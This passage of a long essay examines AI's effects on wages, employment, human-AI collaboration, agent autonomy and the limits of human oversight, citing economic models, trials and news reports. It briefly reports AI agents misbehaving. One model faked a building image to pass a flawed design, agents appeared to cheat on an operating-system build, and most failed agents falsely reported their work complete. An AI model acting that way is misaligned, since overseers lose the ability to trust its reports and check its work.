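Barnett's long-run case rests on the same scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was limited and technology improved slowly, so population growth kept most people close to subsistence. AI workers could multiply in the same way. Better technology would offset the shortage of land only for a while, because productivity can't grow indefinitely. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹. When human wages fell below subsistence in the past, people starved and labour became scarcer, which pushed wages up again. If AI workers needed less energy than a person, they would keep labour plentiful and wages could stay below what people need to survive.

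Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. The argument about physical limits gives little support to that estimate, because nobody expects to reach those limits by 2045. The estimate depends more on his other argument, that people may be able to copy AI workers much faster than they can build railways and factories, which would leave too many workers sharing too little equipment. But he thinks faster innovation could outweigh this effect in the short run. His estimate also covers only wages, and Barnett and colleagues expect people to live on other income.

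Restrepo is more hopeful about wages. He argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse paid than before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to produce. If that paid better than working alongside AI, they would do it. This argument requires labour and computing to be the only scarce inputs. A village that tried to farm without AI would also need land, and a data centre might outbid it. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people own the land, so their income from wages and land together would still rise. However, a farm worker who owns no land would receive none of the income from it, and her wages could still fall.

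### How fast automation spreads

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the transition to full automation. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a line that rises each year. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, some tasks will always remain above the line, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the human brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

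Wages can also collapse before that. In an economy with 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, if machines can do 50 of the tasks, the workers share the other 50, two to a task. Workers remain scarce as long as the machines can do the work of more than 100 people. If machines can do 95 of the tasks, the workers share the last five, 20 to a task, and remain scarce only if the machines can do the work of more than 1,900 people. With fewer machines than that, some workers would be more useful back in the automated tasks, where they would earn no more than a machine. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, factories and computers. Automation hurts workers when it spreads to new tasks faster than people can build the machines to do them.

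Their simulations show how much the speed matters.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
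| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to rise again around year 9 |

The 5-year and 20-year dates come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast of dates. Two further simulations by Korinek and Suh give different results. In one, minerals or other fixed resources receive a tenth of the economy's income, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, which supports Barnett. In the other, machines also do research, and technology improves so fast that wages soar, which supports Smith. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, and nobody knows which would dominate.

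Jones and Tonetti get a similar range of outcomes by changing one assumption in their model, how far automation goes. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100 per cent, because machines do everything else at almost no cost. If machines can do every task by some date, labour's share falls to zero. If machines keep taking over tasks but never quite finish, labour's share stays close to what it is today. The first case still has a drawback for workers, because growth eventually slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks.

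They estimate the speed of automation from the past 70 years of American growth, partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry, incomes in the model would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always required people. They think people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. But labour's long-run share of income depends entirely on whether some tasks are never automated, and tasks that people keep for several decades could still be automated later.

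### Work that people want from other people

People might keep some tasks because buyers prefer human work. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive much competition from AI. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a person. He also argues that parents would not deny a sick child a better diagnosis just because it lacked a human touch. In his model, the human touch is a gap in quality that enough computing power can always close.

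That argument is convincing for diagnosis, where the patient wants to get well and does not much care how. But people watch a marathon because the runners are human, and a faster machine would not improve it. Spectators still follow human chess players, although computers play better. No amount of computing can supply a contest between people, so Restrepo's first assumption fails here, and so does the wage ceiling that depends on it.

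Such work might even become better paid. If the American economy grew tenfold and people spent 6 per cent of the total on human work, workers as a group would earn as much as they do from their present 60 per cent. If people spent 12 per cent, workers would earn twice as much, although labour's share would have fallen by four fifths. The two hosts of Empiricrafting discussed Restrepo's paper. One thinks there is a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after machines can do everything than they are now, while the other remained agnostic. The summary of their discussion gives demand for human work as a possible reason for higher wages.

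It is much less clear that the money would support mass employment. Millions of people can listen to one singer or watch one chess match, so a taste for human performers may enrich a few stars and leave most without a living. Elected office employs few people by design, since a parliament must be small enough to debate, and one priest can marry many couples. Care is more promising because a nurse can comfort only a few patients at once. But a family may want a person for an hour's company and let machines do the lifting, washing and overnight monitoring. Many of the people who need the most care have little money, so much of the demand would depend on what governments would pay for.

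Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They repeat two reasons, from earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, why these jobs may not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify sending defendants before a human one. And if robots became hard to tell from people, a robot priest might do the job perfectly well, or make a few deliberate mistakes so that nobody noticed it was a robot. Buyers who care about human origin would then need certification, as they do for organic food.

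The law could also reserve jobs for people, whether or not consumers wanted human workers. According to Korinek and Suh, enough reserved jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even when machines could do everything. In their baseline scenario, a government that wanted to maximize wage growth would leave automation unrestricted for 14 years and then slow it, giving up a growing share of output. Such a government would need the authority to impose the limit and a reason to accept the lost output. Human wages might then depend on people keeping political power, much of which has until now depended on their work.

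### The labour market since ChatGPT

Two centuries of automation have not produced permanent mass unemployment, and wages have risen enormously. In a talk published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that technology created jobs while people were the bottleneck in production, but that no economic law requires this to continue if machines can replace them. Several groups of economists have looked for signs that the pattern has begun to change.

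In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers and rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent below in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has continued to grow, though more slowly than average.

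Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This is roughly what one would expect if AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than judgement from long practice. It also fits Catalini and colleagues' worry about a future shortage of senior reviewers.

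Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll records. Critics have also blamed rising interest rates, which led many firms to cut hiring at about the same time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners, and added in their August revision that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

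Other evidence from the United States is more reassuring. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by the think tank Brookings, found that the mix of occupations had remained broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI was more widely used than before. It found no significant increase relative to previous summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

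The two sets of findings are compatible. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café is not counted as a programmer in the payroll records, but she is not unemployed either. The survey Fairlie and Wu used also covers far fewer people than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest change in such a narrow group.

The evidence from Europe is divided too. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to a study that Bertheau describes in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026). Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Germany found a 14 per cent fall in full-time employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations.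 But total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 per cent, while it fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed ones. Eurofound, a European Union agency, examined all 27 member countries and found no disproportionate effect on the young, as hiring slowed by about the same proportion among people aged 30 to 49. Eurofound classified occupations by how much workers use AI, whereas ifo classified them by what AI could do. Eurofound also counted everyone from 15 to 29 as young, which may hide a problem among beginners.

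AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though economists have not yet established how much of the change it caused. It has not reduced employment across the economy. There is also little sign yet of the high pay that the drug company's testers earned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have changed how many people they employ but have mostly left base pay alone.

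Even a precise estimate of AI's effect so far would be of little help in predicting the long run. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model based on the economy's past growth, the case in which labour eventually receives all income and the case in which it receives none look the same for about 75 years. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise and then collapse; after a burst of automation, they collapse and then recover. In Restrepo's model, workers can earn unusually high pay for the last tasks that machines cannot do, until machines can do them. Wages could therefore be good in 2026 and later collapse, or be bad and later recover. It would be more informative to know which parts of a job AI still does worse than a person, and how much computing would close the gap.

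## What people still add to AI systems: experiments and deployments

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, and he thought the machines had wiped out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, an online tournament let people enter with any combination of players and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers against a field that included grandmasters with powerful computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust in each kind of position and when to make it look deeper. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong machine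 playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

The advantage of human help had disappeared by about 2013, because programs made so few mistakes that a person who overruled them usually chose a worse move. It had therefore lasted about 15 years at most. The end date is uncertain because nearly all top games in correspondence chess, where players may use computers, now end in draws, so a small human contribution would be hard to detect.

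Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most work is less suited to machines than chess, but experiments suggest that people have already lost their advantage in some other tasks.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports this finding and also cites the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thinks people err both by relying on AI too much, as he has seen courts do in sentencing, and by giving it too little attention, as he has seen doctors do.

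People and AI together did outperform people working alone. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI system may therefore be right to expect better diagnoses, even if the system would do even better alone.

The result also depended on the task. Combinations of people and AI fell short when people had to choose among fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was real or fake. They did better at creating things such as text and images, where a person can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest. But only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, and the average gain there was so uncertain that there may have been none.

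People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. To see why, suppose an AI system answers 1,000 diagnostic questions and a doctor reviews the answers. She corrects half of the errors, but she will also overrule some answers that were right.

| Answers the AI gets right | Errors the doctor corrects | Share of right answers she can spoil before she does harm |
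|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 21% |
| 900 | 50 | 6% |
| 980 | 10 | 1% |

The doctor is equally good at spotting errors in every row. But as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers she could mistakenly change, so she has to be far more selective about when to intervene.

Medical experiments broadly fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained only a small part of its advantage. Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as naming a disease. GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, but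 doctors with GPT-4 did not do detectably better than GPT-4 alone.

"Alone" is a little misleading here, because somebody had already examined each patient, ordered the tests and written up the results, and the researchers had worked out how to phrase the request to GPT-4. Bean and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without this preparation by giving nearly 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asking them to use a language model to work out what might be wrong. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full descriptions directly, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent. Many left out important details or misunderstood the answers. A machine that replaced the doctor would still have to get the facts from the patient, though newer models may do this better.

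Large trials in working hospitals often don't compare AI alone with AI plus a person, the comparison that matters most here. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of them and two read the riskiest, whereas normally two would read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. That is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved the result.

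### How much work agents finish by themselves

Most of these experiments concern single answers, but an AI agent may have to take hundreds of steps, and a person might be needed at any of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult a task agents can complete alone, judged by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that METR expects the agent to complete half the time, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

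In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure for METR by adding longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year.

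A horizon of a week does not mean an agent could replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic tests of success. METR also times people who are new to the problem, like a freelancer on her first day. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very reliable at some tasks and useless at others. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and was inconsistent at the rest.

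The November update included work that depends on judgement, and the models did much worse at it. The models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI companies' records of their own work make agents look less independent than the time horizons do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote.

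In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 35 per cent at launching it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used such records to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and he calculated that extrapolations from METR's measure give figures 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed, since a researcher who knows the code works much faster than a newcomer, by up to a factor of ten according to an estimate Naam cites. That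 would still leave a factor of three or four, which could be explained by real work being messier. OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, however, so his figures do not show that agents have stopped improving.

Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its work depend heavily on what it counts. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. An engineer who no longer types any code may still decide what the code should do and whether to use it. The 26 per cent figure was nevertheless up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, which may be too generous.

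METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The gap between these figures may exist because people overestimate how much AI helps them, or because much of their extra output doesn't lead to better models. METR found that human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

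METR also compared how cheaply people and agents could speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Of the six AI models covered in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that no agent was better value than people on budgets above $3,300, and that some were never better value. Agents may therefore be cheaper for a quick improvement, while people are still cheaper for a difficult one, though stronger models have appeared since.

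### Work for a paying client

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects from outside the AI industry. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, such as drawing floor plans, designing jewellery and editing video. The median job took a person 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

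When the index began in late 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work in 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, this had risen to 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, although it attempted only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it. It would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed all the others. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety says the newest models automate substantially more real freelance work than their predecessors.

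A client would still have rejected about five projects in six. The success rate is much lower than METR's software results would suggest, probably because of both the subject matter and the way people grade the work. But it rose sixfold in less than a year, so it is hardly evidence of a permanent human advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

The index also excludes much of what freelancers do, including physical work, projects that take a long time to evaluate and anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are too self-contained. For example, an architect's client often does not know what she wants until she has seen two or three designs she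 dislikes. An agent that could draw every plan perfectly might still need a person to find out what she wants, or it might learn to ask her itself.

### A proof accepted and two papers rejected

AI now produces mathematical results that no person had obtained. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which is worth $1 million. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November.

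People contributed to the proof without working on it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) wrote that the proof relies on earlier human work that had not received proper credit. People had also chosen the problem and explained why it mattered. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but it cannot establish whether these are the definitions physicists need. Still, the proof shows that AI can do intellectual work that people do not already know how to do.

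AI agents have done less well at AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments on rented chips. People who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

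They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, because nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents also proposed hypotheses similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned them based on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

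The agents also received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, much of which matched what the human experts later wrote. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They did not need people to point out the flaws in their papers, but they did not treat the serious objections as more important than the minor ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there were only five runs even counting two trial runs and a repeat with another company's model and software. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued publicly that AI would remain a technology people direct. But the repeat produced nearly all the same failures, the AI reviewers also disliked the papers, and the team released reviews and logs for others to inspect.

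The same project had earlier asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where certain login details were. Agents can therefore sometimes complete long and messy work. But this task had a clear end point, unlike research, where the researcher has to decide when the question has been answered.

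In a larger and more recent test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers by nine AI agents and found integrity problems in 114. No paper met all the criteria scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

None of these results shows how long people will remain better at research. Kirgis and colleagues tested models whose developers have since produced better ones, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer models. If agents keep failing in the same way while their engineering improves, the case for a lasting human role will be much stronger.

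### The people behind autonomous services

The human contribution has been easy to see so far because researchers measured it, but in commercial services customers may not see it. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that autonomy usually changes human work and moves it to another place or time. He drew on machines in extreme environments, where engineers had tried hardest to do without people. A rover on Mars drives itself over short distances, but scientists on Earth decide where it should go. A military drone has no pilot on board, but it relies on a ground crew, mechanics, and analysts who study what it films. In his view, even a machine that acts alone carries out the intentions of the people who programmed it.

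Robotaxis are a good test of this argument, because Mindell doubted that taking the driver out of the car was the right goal. Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In an ambiguous situation, such as a road that seems closed, a car can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route. The car continues to drive itself. Waymo's rival Cruise relied on people much more. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

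In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, since Cruise's included workers with other duties. People must also clean, charge and repair the cars. Even so, ordinary taxis would need one driver for each car on the road. Mindell was right that human work moves elsewhere, but much less of it may remain.

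Other services have involved more people than customers supposed. In 2024, The Information reported that workers had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 at Amazon's checkout-free shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers take. Amazon disputed the figure and said the workers mainly labelled data to improve the system. If Amazon was right, this labelling was helping to remove the need for human reviewers.

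Data workers also contribute to AI before anybody uses it. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a system to filter out such text. Each label may affect millions of later conversations in which no person takes part. An AI system can therefore operate entirely without people even though much of its ability comes from human work. That work continues as long as developers need new examples, but the number of people it employs depends on how much models can learn from automatic tests or from one another.

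Skilled people can also do much of the work when they write the instructions. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that this prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had also rerun the task with new safeguards after agents appeared to cheat. Google said that nobody corrected the agents during the final run, but did not say how many attempts people had made before then or how long they had spent on the prompt. The achievement was still considerable, but $900 was not the full cost of the operating system.

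### Why automatic checks matter so much

Narayanan's rule that AI does best where results are easy to verify has two main explanations. During training, developers can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and use an automatic check to strengthen whatever led to a correct answer. After training, they can run many attempts and keep one that passes the check.

If an agent solves a hard problem in only 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99 per cent. When the problem is to prove a theorem, a proof checker can find the successful attempts, and no person needs to read the others. But suppose the agent is designing a building, and the only available judge is another AI that accepts every good design and a fifth of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, it would accept about five good ones and 19 bad ones. Someone who knows enough to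 recognise a good design would then have to look through those 24 to find the five worth building.

The Remote Labor Index team tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge. According to The Decoder, the judge ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. To discover this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

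Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking their work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, includes results from ten AI models running in the same coding software. In 641 of 849 failed runs, the agent ended with a message saying the work was complete, so a person relying on those messages would have missed about three quarters of the failures.

However, judging quality may not remain a human speciality. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. Earlier studies had conflicting results. A study of 119 medical articles found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but in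 a smaller study, editors who did not know which reviews came from AI mostly preferred the AI ones.

Reviewing research well is easier than doing it, as the agents' caveats showed. But if AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents on research, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because both papers in their study were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

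People's advantage at judging open-ended work is therefore better evidence of a temporary stage than of a permanent division of labour. The same is true when people correct a diagnosis, rescue a stuck agent or tell a robotaxi that a road is closed. They help because they are better at something, and a more capable system might need less of that help. The stage could be long, because research questions change as soon as somebody answers them, unlike the fixed rules against which chess programs improved, and some results, such as those of clinical trials, take years to arrive.

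People can also contribute without being better than the machine. A patient is the only person who feels her pain, and she may care more about being able to work than about living slightly longer. A client decides whether she wants a bigger kitchen or a second bathroom. AI may become good at predicting such preferences, but its predictions are right only if they match what the person wants. This role can last as long as AI works for people, whatever its abilities. It does not guarantee anyone a job, since patients and clients usually pay for the work rather than earn money from it.

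Even a client who knows exactly what she wants has to find out whether she got it. She can choose between two floor plans by taste, but to find out whether the building will stand up, she has to ask an engineer or trust an AI.

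## Whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's work is a safeguard only if that person really checks it. Suppose an AI system designs a block of flats and the law requires a structural engineer to approve the plans. Her oversight is effective if she can follow the calculations, refuse to sign and hold up construction while she investigates. It is only nominal if she has twenty minutes for each building and knows that her employer will replace her if she causes delays. Her signature looks the same either way, so a tenant or a regulator cannot tell from the paperwork whether her oversight was effective.

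Oversight depends on timing as much as on understanding. An engineer may understand a building perfectly, but if she finds a flaw only after the tenants have moved in, she is too late to prevent the danger.

### What automation does to its supervisors

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when a computer takes over most of the control of an industrial plant or aircraft, the operator's remaining job can become harder. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including handling unforeseen emergencies. In an emergency, the operator needs more skill than before but has less, because she no longer gets daily practice running the plant.

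Bainbridge noticed that the problem was hard to see in the first automated plants, because the people watching them had previously run them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. She also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

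In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Doctors show signs of the same loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

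People also follow bad advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified about 46 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong, which was still far worse than when it was right. A good system would be wrong less often, but its users would probably trust it more as a result.

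### When the law requires a person

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these rules require, and that the rules make matters worse by helping agencies justify systems they should not use. For example, a welfare office might answer complaints about an inaccurate fraud detector by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision, but a caseworker with 200 cases a day will rarely overrule the detector.

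Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would review this justification before the agency adopted the system. Human review could still pass that test. A caseworker with an hour for each appeal and the authority to reverse decisions might correct many of the detector's mistakes, but the agency would need to show that she does.

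A reviewer can also end up taking the blame when a system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

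In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

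Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

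Article 14 describes effective oversight well, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help overseers much. The radiologists presumably knew that software makes mistakes, yet the less experienced ones usually followed it.

The EU has postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Because the article covers particular uses, it does little to regulate how AI companies supervise agents working in their own laboratories.

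### Watching the most capable models

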